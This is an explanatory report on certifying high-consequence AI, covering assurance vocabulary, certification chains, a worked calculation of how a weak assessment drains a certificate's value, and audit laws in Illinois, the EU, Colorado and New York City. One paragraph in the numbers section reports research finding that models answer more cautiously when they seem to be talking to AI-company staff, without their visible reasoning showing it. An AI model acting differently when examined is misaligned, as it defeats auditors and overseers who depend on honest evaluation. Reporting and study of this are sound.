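# Certifying High-Consequence Uses of AI: Standards, Certifiers and the Assurance Evidence They Need

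## What certification is and why it depends on assurance

Certification is a formal statement by an independent body that something meets stated requirements. Many countries require it for aircraft, medical devices and electrical goods, and governments have begun to require or encourage something similar for artificial intelligence. They are mainly concerned with consequential uses, those whose failure could seriously harm people's health, safety, rights or livelihood. Certification depends on assurance, the work of producing and checking evidence that a system behaves acceptably in its intended use.

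According to MITRE's *AI Assurance* (2024), consequential uses of AI will need effective regulation and certification programmes, which will rely on effective assurance. MITRE, a US non-profit company that runs six federally funded research centres, recorded this as a point made by government experts at a summit it held on June 6, 2024, and gave no argument for it. Thirteen government experts spoke at the summit, and more than 150 people attended from more than 20 agencies, whose work ranges from public services to national security. Only invited federal agencies and some MITRE staff could attend, and they could repeat what they heard but not who said it.

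MITRE worried that the science and engineering of AI assurance were still at an early stage, and it named two gaps. Nobody could quickly apply the existing tools to a particular application, and nobody had a good way to judge how consequential a system is and therefore how much assurance it needs. Several speakers thought that AI could borrow from cybersecurity and from software assurance, which is mature. But a trained model has to be developed and integrated in ways that the older practices do not clearly cover. The panelists still had basic questions, such as what to test, how to test at scale, and how to specify the conditions in which a system is meant to operate.

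MITRE had a stake in the speakers' remedy, a national network of assurance laboratories with a central role for research centres of the kind MITRE runs. It had opened such a laboratory three months before. Still, the speakers' diagnosis has held up. Fifteen months later, the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) found that technical standards for AI were still developing, the quality of assurance services was unclear, and the market was not yet mature enough to get the full benefit of certifying assurance methods or accrediting the firms that use them.

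### The vocabulary

The word "assurance" comes from accountancy. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) defines it as measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy a system is. MITRE defines it more broadly, as a process for discovering, assessing and managing risk throughout a system's life. The difference matters because someone who helps manage a risk and then reports on how well it is managed is assessing their own work. Certification requires the narrower activity, and someone other than the system's maker must do at least part of it.

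Conformity assessment is the umbrella term for showing that something meets requirements. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for this vocabulary, defines it as a "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled" and adds that the demonstration can come out negative. The standard sorts the activity by who performs it:

- The maker may do it (first-party assessment). A consultant whom the maker hires and controls still counts as the maker.
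- The buyer or user may do it, or an organisation that represents their interests (second-party assessment). A hospital that tries out a diagnostic tool before buying it is an example.
- A body may do it that is independent of the maker and has no interest in using the product (third-party assessment).

Tests, inspections and audits yield evidence, which somebody must then review to decide whether to vouch for the product. The resulting statement is called a supplier's declaration of conformity if the maker issues it and a certification if an independent body does. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explained that regulators generally accept a supplier's declaration where the consequences of a faulty product are low, where penalties are adequate, or where somebody can pull the product off the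 market. High-consequence uses of AI fail the first condition by definition, which is the main argument for an outside certifier.

An audit is a process of gathering information about something and judging objectively how far it meets requirements. According to a note in ISO/IEC's definition, someone must set those requirements beforehand. In discussions of AI, people use the word more loosely, often for any outside examination of a system. An audit in the strict sense can lead to a certificate or only to a report.

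*Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), treats licensing as mandatory certification before release. NTIA's request for public comments drew strong support, including from OpenAI, for licensing high-risk foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built. Engine, which represents start-ups, objected that licences would protect big companies with a "regulatory moat". NTIA thought it impractical to require certification for all AI systems.

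Accreditation, a term newcomers often misapply, is for the organisations that assess AI systems, not for the systems themselves. An accreditation body examines certifiers, laboratories and inspectors, and attests that they are competent to do a particular job.

### One certificate from the test bench to the regulator

A wireless router sold in the United States shows how these roles fit together. It needs a certificate because it contains a radio transmitter, and Carnahan and Phelps described the system that produces one. A laboratory tests sample units using a set method and reports the data. A private certifier approved by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) compares the evidence with the requirements and issues or refuses the certificate. An accreditation body checks both organizations against international standards, ISO/IEC 17025 for the laboratory and ISO/IEC 17065 for the certifier.

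The FCC is the top-level regulator. It also requires certifiers to keep checking products after certifying them. Certifiers must take more samples from the supplier or from shops, test them, and report to the FCC each year on what they found and what they did about any failures.

Accreditation bodies declare their own compliance with a standard for accreditation bodies, and staff from similar bodies may check it. The certification chain, which exists to replace the maker's word, therefore ends in a self-declaration backed by peer review. This works tolerably well for routers, largely because the underlying measurements are good. If a certifier approves a transmitter that causes interference, somebody else can measure the interference.

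Each level above the laboratory checks the people on the level below. The accreditor does not test the router, and the regulator mostly does not either, so facts about the router come only from the laboratory's tests and from later sampling, which is more testing of the same kind. The upper levels can make it more likely that the laboratory did its job honestly and well, but they cannot supply a measurement that the laboratory had no means of making.

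For AI, the upper part of the chain is taking shape, but the bottom is in doubt. UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, is developing accreditation for certifiers that work to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. These certificates cover an organisation's processes, not the performance of any one product. In its roadmap, the UK government noted that the standards available to accredited certifiers are still few and narrow, and it expected accreditation to do little for quality in the near term.

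### Why a certificate can be no better than its assessment

The claim from the MITRE summit can be put as an argument with three premises:

1. The people who rely on an AI system, or who bear its consequences, cannot inspect it themselves.
2. A certificate stands in for the inspection that they cannot make.
3. A certificate carries only the information that the assessment behind it produced.

*Conclusion:* where the assessment cannot tell safe systems from unsafe ones, the certificate cannot either, whatever the standing of the body that signs it.

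Premise 1 is plainly true of a patient or a job applicant, but less obviously true of a large hospital or a bank, which can run its own trials. Yet the UK government reported that even professional assurance firms often fail to get the information they need, because clients fear for commercial secrets or have never kept proper records. Access to files may not be enough either. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (September 2026) that an auditor with a million documents gets no further than one with none. He said auditors mainly need access to people. If he is right, an ordinary buyer has little chance of assessing a system alone.

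Premise 2 describes what certificates are for. In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) describe how the Chicago Board of Trade began grading grain in the nineteenth century. Before then, quality varied so much that buyers had to inspect each wagonload and trust the seller about the grain they couldn't see. Once the board defined grades and had inspectors apply them, a receipt meant the same thing to everyone, and buyers no longer had to check the grain themselves. This saves buyers work, but it also means they will not notice if the grades become meaningless.

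The argument depends mostly on premise 3. According to Carnahan and Phelps, the information in a certificate depends on the assessor's competence, consistency and impartiality, on the kinds of checks performed, and on whether the standard fits the purpose. In their example, a certificate is meant to give confidence in a coffee pot's electrical safety, but the standard covers the cord and not the heating element. Even if an honest laboratory does everything right, the certificate won't justify that confidence. An AI equivalent would be a certificate for a medical chatbot that was tested on exam-style questions but not with confused or frightened users.

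A fair objection to premise 3 is that buyers might learn from a certificate that the maker was willing to be examined, as well as how the system did on the test. If makers of bad systems don't apply, a certificate could be strong evidence that a system is good even if the test is weak. This effect is probably real for voluntary schemes. But makers of bad systems stay away only if they expect to be caught, so the signal still depends on the quality of the assessment. Mandatory certification removes the signal because every maker has to apply.

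#### The numbers

An example with invented figures shows how fast a certificate loses its value. Suppose 1,000 systems come up for certification, 100 of them are unsafe, and 95% of the safe ones pass. In reality, "unsafe" is a matter of degree. Of the 900 safe systems, 855 get a certificate. How much the certificate tells a buyer then depends on how many of the 100 unsafe systems the assessment catches.

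If the assessment catches 60% of the unsafe systems, 40 of the 895 certified systems are unsafe, or about 4.5%. A buyer who insists on a certificate has therefore cut the risk of getting an unsafe system from 10% to about 4.5%. If the assessment catches only 10%, 90 of the 945 certified systems are unsafe, or about 9.5%, so the certificate gives the buyer almost no information.

In general, let *u* be the share of systems that are unsafe, *s* the share of safe systems that pass, and *c* the share of unsafe systems that the assessment catches. The unsafe share among certified systems is then

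*u*(1 − *c*) / [*u*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *u*)*s*].

| Unsafe systems caught | Unsafe systems certified | All systems certified | Unsafe share of certified systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 950 | 10.0% |
| 10% | 90 | 945 | 9.5% |
| 60% | 40 | 895 | 4.5% |
| 90% | 10 | 865 | 1.2% |
| 99% | 1 | 856 | 0.1% |

At a catch rate of 5%, the certificate is worthless because safe and unsafe systems pass equally often. To bring the unsafe share of certified systems down to 1%, the assessment must catch a little over 91% of unsafe systems. The result also depends on how many systems were unsafe to begin with. If 30% were unsafe, the assessment that catches 60% of them would leave about 15% of certified systems unsafe, a larger share than in the original example with no certification at all.

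The weak assessment, with its 10% catch rate, also refuses safe systems. Of the 55 systems it refuses, 45 are safe, and their makers lose sales or pay for unnecessary repairs.

A poor certificate can also leave the public worse off than none, even when everyone involved is honest, because certification can encourage people to adopt AI. Governments want assurance partly for this reason, as the UK government says throughout its roadmap. Under the weak assessment, the chance that a given certified system is unsafe falls by about a twentieth. If certificates raise the number of systems in use by more than about 5%, more unsafe systems are in use than before. With the 60% assessment, use would have to more than double before that happened.

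Nobody knows *c* for most assessments of AI. Measuring it requires giving assessors systems already known to be unsafe and counting how many they notice. The indirect evidence is not encouraging. The UK government cited a World Privacy Forum finding that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could themselves cause harm. Krywko also described work by Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, which kept the tasks the same and varied who the model appeared to be talking to. Models gave somewhat more cautious answers to people who seemed to work at AI companies. The effects were small on average, but the newer models' visible reasoning no longer showed that they had recognised the person. When a system behaves better in front of its examiners, *c* falls and the assessment results don't show it.

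### Mandates first or methods first

Hardly anyone in this debate denies that AI assurance is young. The disagreement is over how it should mature, and it became most intense in Illinois, where the governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. The law requires large developers of frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time) to hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028.

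Supporters of the Illinois law think regulation should not wait for auditing methods, because they believe the methods will not be developed without it. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) calls the law a catalyst for auditing expertise, standards and methods across the country, and notes that everyone has until 2028 to prepare. Economic incentives support their view, since few people train for a profession that has no clients and few investors fund tests that no one has to pass. Some of the best evidence for this comes from the UK, which has no such mandate. Its government found that market incentives to invest in new assurance methods were weak and that assurance firms could not find staff with the full range of skills.

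History also supports them, though less than they suggest. Malackowski and Malackowski, who run an AI assurance company and so stand to gain from audits, conceded that the Illinois law "describes a profession that does not exist" and argued that such professions begin this way. They cited grain inspectors, Underwriters Laboratories, which an insurance investigator founded in Chicago in 1894 when electrical fires were destroying buildings, and the US Securities Acts of 1933 and 1934, which built an auditing profession around company accounts. But the demand for grain grades came from traders, and the demand for electrical testing at least partly from insurers. Only the Securities Acts are a clear case of a legal mandate, and accountants had been auditing company books for decades by then. In all these cases somebody had a workable way to measure what needed checking, or could readily devise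 one. The cases are therefore good evidence that demand builds a profession, but weak evidence that a law can produce a method that doesn't yet exist.

Critics reply that a mandate without usable methods brings delay or empty paperwork. Technology trade associations made this point most bluntly. NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) describes an impossible burden, with penalties of up to $3 million and no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods. In a later letter asking the governor to veto the bill, NetChoice (2026) wrote, "Companies cannot comply with auditing standards that do not yet exist." CCIA (2026), another trade association, added that nobody licenses or oversees the would-be auditors. The associations' description of the field is close to the Malackowskis', although the associations lobby for companies that would rather not be regulated,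 and two of the developers most affected, Anthropic and OpenAI, backed the bill.

One documented delay is the European Union's postponement of its AI Act duties for high-risk systems to late 2027 and 2028. The usual example of empty paperwork is New York City's 2021 law requiring audits of AI hiring tools. In the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026), Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva wrote that the law seems to have been too narrow in scope to change employers' behavior much. This failure is slightly different, because it came from the law's scope rather than a lack of ways to measure bias, but it shows that a legal duty to audit can exist for years without doing much.

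The UK government raised the concern that certifying assurance methods while experts still disagree about them may suggest a consensus that does not exist. A certificate is also static, so a firm that holds one has a reason not to adopt better methods when they appear.

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), then a UK government unit, interviewed experts from fields that included aerospace, nuclear safety, cybersecurity and medical devices. CDEI's *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023) reports that certification was consistently one of the last parts of governance to mature, after principles, standards and assessment techniques. CDEI still advised against waiting passively, and observed that in aerospace and nuclear safety, rules from above created the need for certification schemes.

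Certification still lacks people, agreed procedures and access to company records. Money and legal duties can produce all of those within a few years, so the 2028 start date in Illinois looks tight but not absurd for that purpose. Certification also lacks some of the knowledge it needs. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said of models that adapt to their audience without showing it: "We don't really know how to solve it as a field." A statute can fund work on that problem but cannot guarantee a solution by a given date.

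The balance therefore varies by use. *Mind the Gap*, an essay from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, argues that some assurance techniques already work for narrower applications of AI, while those for systems built on large language models are still at an early stage. A mandate is easier to defend for a tool with one task and a measurable error rate than for a general-purpose model. Broader assurance methods are still being tested. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), for example, offers a prototype that combines interview questions, a chart of responsibilities, and a scale for rating the maturity of a developer's practices.

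Governments that do not want to risk a mandate can build up the supply of assessors first. California has chosen to designate expert auditors without obliging anyone to hire them. The UK has set aside £11 million for new assurance techniques and convened a consortium to draft a code of ethics and a skills framework. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (June 2026) reports that the national measurement laboratory and the AI Security Institute anchor the consortium's work on measurement. The risk is that auditors with no guaranteed clients may never become numerous or good, which was the mandate's supporters' initial concern.

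Illinois was able to legislate before assurance methods were ready because it required a narrower audit. Its auditors will check whether a developer followed its own published safety framework, not whether the model is dangerous or the safeguards are adequate. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights defended this narrow scope because safety benchmarks remain contested, but acknowledged that several developers' frameworks are too vague to audit at all. Even a flawless audit of this kind could have a low catch rate in the calculation above, since a developer can fully comply with a poor framework. In 2028, an auditor can honestly attest that a developer followed its framework, provided that the public does not read this as a finding that the model is safe.

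## Deciding which uses of AI must be certified

A law that requires certificates has to say which systems need one. Illinois drew its line around the largest developers, but most lawmakers start from what a system does. They have four ways to set the scope, and most laws combine at least two:

- **A list of uses.** The law names activities, such as hiring or lending, and covers the AI that people use for them.
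- **The severity and likelihood of harm.** Somebody estimates how badly a system could hurt people and how often, and the law covers systems above some level.
- **The AI's role in a decision.** The law covers a system if people rely on its output heavily enough.
- **The capability or size of the model.** The law covers models above a threshold, whatever people use them for.

Three invented systems show how differently these tests sort the same products.

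| Would the test cover it? | List of uses | Estimated harm | Role in a decision | Model capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small model that ranks job applicants | Yes, if the list includes hiring | Depends on the estimate | Yes, if the employer leans on the ranking | No |
| Software that adjusts the gas mixture in a home boiler | Only if the list includes gas appliances | Probably | No, because it decides nothing about a person | No |
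| A large general chatbot that people ask about chest pain | Not unless its maker sells it for medical advice | Depends on whether the assessor counts that use | No, for the same reason as the boiler | Yes |

A list is the easiest test to apply, because a company can usually tell from reading it whether its use of AI is covered. But any list reflects what its drafters were worried about. Colorado's list covers renting a home but leaves out policing, while the EU's covers policing but does not name private renting.

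Laws on frontier models rely on a capability threshold because it lets a regulator act before anyone knows what a model will be used for. However, the threshold doesn't cover a small model that ranks applicants, even though that model may be used to reject thousands of people.

Estimating harm comes closest to what lawmakers care about, but it is the hardest test to apply. Experts at MITRE's 2024 summit said that nobody had a good way to judge how consequential a system is. In the assurance process that MITRE published the same month, an assessor consults authoritative sources, subject experts and early tests, then makes a qualitative estimate of how severe and how likely each harm is. MITRE acknowledged that people understand the risks of AI less well than those in mature fields such as machinery safety. It also warned that people may know the general risks of a general-purpose model but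 not its risks in a particular job.

Without measured failure rates, the estimates can differ widely. Suppose a symptom-checking chatbot handles a million conversations a year. If one in 100,000 leads to serious harm, 10 people are hurt each year. At one in 10,000, the number is 100. Two competent experts could easily disagree by that much before the product is in use. The test is also somewhat circular, because MITRE's assessor needs details of the system's design and implementation to make the estimate. Much of the assessment therefore has to happen before anyone knows whether the law requires one.

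### The EU's two routes to "high-risk"

The EU's AI Act calls systems that must meet its full requirements "high-risk". It identifies them mostly through lists, with a test of harm for borderline cases. A system can qualify as high-risk in two ways.

The product route applies to AI that is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, such as a medical device or a lift, or a safety component of one. It applies only if those laws also require a third party to assess the product.

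The other route is Annex III of the Act, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, law enforcement, migration and border control, courts and elections, and essential services such as credit and public benefits. The annex names particular uses within each area, so it covers software that scores a borrower's creditworthiness but not software that detects financial fraud.

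Not every high-risk use needs an outside certifier. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems can currently require a notified body, which is a certifier designated by a member state. Some product makers can also assess themselves if they follow the right standards. The duties start in December 2027 for Annex III uses and in August 2028 for products.

#### What counts as a safety component

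The product route depends on the term "safety component", which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed in July 2026. A component qualifies if it performs a safety function, or if its failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property. The amendment added that a component performs a safety function only if its intended purpose, as determined by the provider, is to prevent or reduce such dangers.

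A new paragraph in Article 6 excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of functions such as convenience, user assistance, quality control and performance optimisation. The next paragraph, also new, brings back any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

The maker of the boiler software in the table intends it to save fuel, which is performance optimisation, so the software has no safety function. But if the software fails, a bad gas mixture can produce carbon monoxide, which brings the software back within scope. The maker might reply that a separate sensor shuts off the burner before carbon monoxide builds up. The article does not specify whether to take such backups into account when judging a failure.

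Whether software that assigns lift cars to waiting passengers counts as a safety component may depend on the building. The software is meant to shorten queues, and if it fails in an office tower, people wait in the lobby, so it is not a safety component there. In a hospital, the same failure could stop a patient from reaching an operating theatre. The article's test is whether a failure "would endanger health and safety", but it does not specify how direct the danger must be.

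The narrowing is therefore smaller than it first appears. A provider can avoid the safety-function test by how it describes its product's purpose, but the description doesn't change what happens when the product breaks. Another change may remove more products from the high-risk category. The amendment excludes products that need a third-party assessment only for reasons other than health and safety, such as radio interference, so a wireless router's AI would no longer become high-risk because of the router's transmitter.

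The regulation also moved machinery out of the AI Act's main regime. AI requirements for factory robots and similar machines will instead come through the EU's machinery law, which the European Commission must amend to give a consistent level of protection.

#### Opting out on the record

A provider whose system appears in Annex III can still exempt it by concluding that it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Systems that profile people cannot be exempted. The provider must write down its reasoning before selling the system, register the system in an EU database, and show authorities the assessment if they ask. The 2026 regulation kept the registration requirement but simplified it.

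### "Consequential decisions" in Colorado

American state and city laws on automated decisions generally cover a decision based on what it concerns and how much the AI influenced it. The main example is Colorado, which in 2024 became the first state to pass a comprehensive AI statute and in May 2026 replaced it with *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026).

The new act defines a consequential decision as one about a person's access, eligibility, selection or compensation in any of seven areas: education, employment, buying or renting a home in Colorado, financial services, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits. The definition also covers prices and terms bad enough to shut a person out in practice.

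A system falls under the act if its output "materially influences" such a decision. That means the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for instance by scoring, ranking or recommending people. The attorney general may write further rules on what the phrase covers, including presumptions and examples.

The act excludes many uses, including advertising, content moderation, fraud prevention and routine scheduling. It also excludes tools that only summarise information for a human reviewer, unless they produce a score, prediction or other inference that sways the result. A general chatbot is excluded if nobody markets, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and its use policy forbids that use. FDA-regulated medical devices are exempt, and health-care providers and insurers subject to the federal health privacy law, HIPAA, are exempt for most purposes. So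 although the act covers health care, many of the organisations that provide it have to do little more than give patients a general notice.

Colorado's act does not require certification. According to *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the legislature dropped the earlier statute's risk-management programmes and impact assessments, which would have produced some of the evidence a certifier needs. The remaining duties are to document the system, tell people about it, explain bad outcomes, let people correct wrong data, and offer human review where commercially reasonable.

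The act does not bind anyone yet, either. Apart from some provisions on rulemaking and funding, it takes effect on January 1, 2027, and covers only decisions made from that date. Enforcement may come later. The AI developer xAI sued to block the 2024 statute, and the attorney general agreed to hold off on enforcing it. The resulting federal court order also covers the replacement act, and protects conduct from enforcement if it occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. Accounts differ on the deadline for that request. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine gave June 11, 2026 as the latest date, while the legal news site LawFuel tied the deadline to the end of the state's rulemaking.

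An older Colorado statute, the Colorado Privacy Act, distinguishes more levels of AI involvement. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, people can opt out of profiling for important decisions if the process is fully automated or a human merely reviews it. If a human is properly involved, a company may refuse the opt-out as long as it provides certain information about the decision.

### New York City's Local Law 144

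New York City's Local Law 144 requires outside bias audits of commercial algorithms, but it leaves the user of a system to decide whether the law applies. The city enacted the law in 2021, and it took effect in July 2023 after two delays. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study by researchers at Cornell University and the research institute Data & Society, calls it the first law anywhere to mandate such audits.

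New York City's Local Law 144 requires an employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" in hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor check it every year, post the results on its website, and notify applicants. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, or gives them a high score, and divides each group's rate by the highest rate among the groups. In US employment practice, a ratio below 0.8 is a conventional warning sign of discrimination. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can post a very low one and still comply with it, though other discrimination laws apply.

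#### The trigger

The city council wrote the law for tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces it, then defined those words tightly. A tool that produces a score or ranking counts only if the employer does one of three things:

- relies on that output alone;
- gives it more weight than any other criterion;
- uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement.

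Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* objected that the draft rule was narrower than the council intended.

Suppose one employer weights a tool's score at 40%, and an interview and a work sample at 30% each. The employer needs an audit because the score outweighs each of the other criteria. A second employer weights the same tool's score at 50% and an interview at 50%. This employer relies on the tool more but needs no audit, because the score doesn't outweigh the interview. Colorado's wording would cover both employers.

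#### What the students found

In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell students looked for audits and notices from 391 employers. They searched as a job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. After checking the students' findings and writing to the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

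These figures do not show that 95% of employers broke the law. An employer without a posted audit might use no such tool, have never heard of the law, have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or have hidden a bad result. The researchers called this "null compliance", because an outsider cannot tell whether such an employer is breaking the law. The sample also over-represented employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices sent later in the process.

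The researchers also wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. Some of those surely used no tool, but the definition made it easy for the others to decide that their tools were not covered. One employer posted a bias audit and prefaced it with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool did not meet the definition.

The audits that did appear looked suspiciously good. Of 386 published ratios, only nine fell below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that threshold, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have a reason to withhold an audit, or to avoid one by reading the definition narrowly, because a bad ratio is evidence for a discrimination lawsuit, which can cost far more than the city's fines.

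#### The Comptroller's audit

New York City relied on complaints to find violations of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, but applicants rarely know that a tool has scored them, let alone how much weight the score had. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller judged the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller criticised the city's handling of complaints and found its compliance reviews inaccurate. The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

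According to a second-hand account of that audit on the website AI Audits USA, the city had examined 32 companies and flagged one problem, while the Comptroller's team found at least 17 potential violations in the same group. The department has since promised more proactive enforcement.

If that figure is right, the narrow trigger was only part of the problem, because the Comptroller's team found the potential violations under the same law. The Center for Democracy and Technology's view that the law was too narrow to change employers' behavior much is plausible, but the Cornell data cannot confirm it. The data include a small counterexample, an employer that uses such tools elsewhere but stopped using them for New York jobs because of the law, though it is unknown whether that made its hiring fairer.

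*Null Compliance* recommends basing the law's coverage on a system's purpose. The law would cover any tool that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. This would close the 50-50 loophole, and the same software would no longer need an audit at one company but not at another. It would also cover scores that recruiters barely look at.

### Too wide or too narrow

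A scope that is too wide adds expense and delay, and not only for AI companies. In a comment published with the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, the New York hospital system NYU Langone Health said that giving candidates ten business days' notice before using a tool would delay the hiring of nurses. It had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posts in a year. The complaint was about the notice, not the audit, but it shows how a rule meant for employers can affect patients. Another commenter argued that the alternative to a hiring tool is often a recruiter who glances at a CV for ten seconds and leaves nothing to audit. If the legal requirements apply only to tools, some employers may go back to having recruiters screen CVs.

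Requiring certification for a wide range of AI uses burdens small firms most, because much of the cost of an assessment is the same for a company of any size. The European Union responded by letting small and medium-sized providers, and some slightly larger ones, file simpler documentation. It still requires the same level of protection from them, which seems right, because a small company's device can harm a patient as badly as a large company's.

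If a law requires certification for too many systems, it can easily weaken the assessments, especially in the first years of a scheme, before the number of certifiers has grown to meet demand. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 of a country's 1,000 systems are unsafe and its certifiers have 10,000 hours a year between them. A narrow law covers 200 systems, including 60 of the unsafe ones. Certifiers spend 50 hours on each system and catch 80% of the unsafe ones they assess, so they stop 48 and certify 12. A wide law covers all 1,000 systems, which leaves 10 hours for each. If the hurried certifiers catch only 30% of the unsafe systems, they stop 30 and certify 70. The wide law would stop more unsafe systems than the narrow one only if hurried certifiers still caught more than 48% of them.

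The harm from a scope that is too narrow is harder to notice. In the same example, certifiers never examine 40 unsafe systems under the narrow law. The people these systems harm may not know that an AI was involved, so they do not complain, whereas companies know what a wide law would cost them and say so. Industry pressure and xAI's lawsuit helped bring about Colorado's retreat, and the EU narrowed its own definition two months later. The EU gave the fair reason that the old definition was unclear and risked classing more systems as high-risk than their dangers justified. Even so, lawmakers hear much more about scopes that are too wide than about scopes that are too narrow, and they should probably allow for that.

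The right balance also depends on the harm and on the certifiers available. A wide scope is easier to justify where a failure can kill and certifiers already exist, as with medical devices and gas appliances. In hiring and lending, the certifiers are newer and the harm is spread over many people, so a government might reasonably start with fewer systems and examine them properly.

The EU's registration rule requires a provider that claims the Annex III exemption to leave a record that an authority can check, whereas an employer in New York can decide that the law does not apply to it without telling anyone. This simple protection does not help if a provider never considers whether the rules apply to it, or if the authority never checks. The Comptroller's findings suggest that the second problem is real.

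## Choosing the standard to certify against

Once a law covers a use of AI, somebody has to choose which standard the certifier will check the system against. In *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) cited a count of more than 1,400 international standards on AI and related subjects, and wrote that firms are unsure which ones to follow.

A useful way to sort standards is by what a pass would show. A management-system standard covers how an organisation runs its processes, so a pass shows that the processes exist and that staff follow them. A process standard covers how an organisation builds and maintains one system. A performance standard sets a result the system must reach in a test.

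### One X-ray tool, three standards

Suppose a company sells hospitals software that reads chest X-rays and flags suspected collapsed lungs. The company, the software and the figures are invented.

Under a management-system standard, the certifier mostly examines the company. The certifier looks for an AI policy, named people with responsibility, a procedure for assessing risks, and evidence that managers act when something goes wrong. The company could pass even if its software missed a third of collapsed lungs, as long as the company recorded the misses and was working to reduce them. The same certificate can cover everything the company makes.

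The draft European standard on AI risk management, prEN 18228, is a process standard. StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management (CEN/CENELEC JTC21)* describes a process that helps a provider identify a system's hazards, estimate the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, control them, and monitor whether the controls work. Our company might notice that X-rays taken at a patient's bedside are blurrier, and add a warning for the radiologist. A pass would show that the company did this work for this tool, but not that the remaining risk is small. DIN, the German standards body, notes that the draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The company could decide that missing one collapsed lung in ten is acceptable because a radiologist also reads every image.

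A performance standard might require the software to catch 95% of collapsed lungs in a test. Suppose the test has 1,000 X-rays of collapsed lungs, 900 from patients who could stand and 100 taken at the bedside. The software catches 97% of the standing cases (873) and 77% of the bedside cases (77). It catches 950 in total, so it passes. An intensive care unit, where nearly all X-rays are taken at the bedside, would have a certified tool that misses almost one collapsed lung in four. A separate threshold for bedside images would solve the problem, but the standard's drafters would have to anticipate the need for one.

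Of the three, only the performance standard measures how well the tool works. It is the hardest to write because each use needs its own test and its own agreement on what is good enough, whereas one management-system standard can serve both a bank and a maker of X-ray software. That is probably why management-system standards for AI came first. A careful hospital would want all three, since a performance test covers only the version tested and the hazards its designers included.

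### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the main international management-system standard for AI. It requires an organisation to define which activities its AI management system covers, secure the commitment of its leaders, plan for risks, provide staff and resources, operate its controls, check the results and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists reference controls, and the organisation records which of them apply.

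A certifier normally reads the organisation's documents first, then visits to see whether staff follow them. For each requirement, the auditor looks for evidence and records one of four findings:

- conformity;
- an opportunity for improvement, where the organisation meets the requirement but could do better;
- a minor nonconformity;
- a major nonconformity, for a failure that is widespread or has serious consequences.

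The organisation normally has to fix major nonconformities before it gets a certificate. The certificate usually lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the certifiers.

#### What a finding of conformity leaves out

In *CEDAR-42001*, Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2026) tried to show how much an audit of this kind can miss. They split the standard into 159 requirements and assessed a robot company, Meridian Robotics, against each. For each requirement, they recorded the ordinary audit finding, then scored the practice behind it from 0 to 4 on five scales. They classed a practice as high assurance if its scores for monitoring, improvement and coordination across the system averaged at least 2.5.

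Meridian conformed to 143 of the 159 requirements (89.9%), but only 49 of those 143 practices (34.3%) reached high assurance. Other reasonable definitions of high assurance gave figures from 22.4% to 46.2%.

Surve and colleagues invented Meridian, wrote its records, gave it a mixture of strengths and weaknesses, and chose the scales and thresholds. They warned that the percentages describe their example and not real organisations, and they have not yet established whether independent assessors would give the same scores. A buyer therefore cannot use the study to estimate how many certified companies have weak practices. Meridian would not have been certified as it stood, because the audit also found seven major nonconformities.

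The example is more useful for showing where weaknesses can go unnoticed. Meridian had a well-tested emergency stop, but nobody monitored how its AI models performed in service. Meridian had also left the network that carries stop messages to its robots outside its management system. The organisation seeking an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate proposes the certificate's scope, so a buyer should read the scope first.

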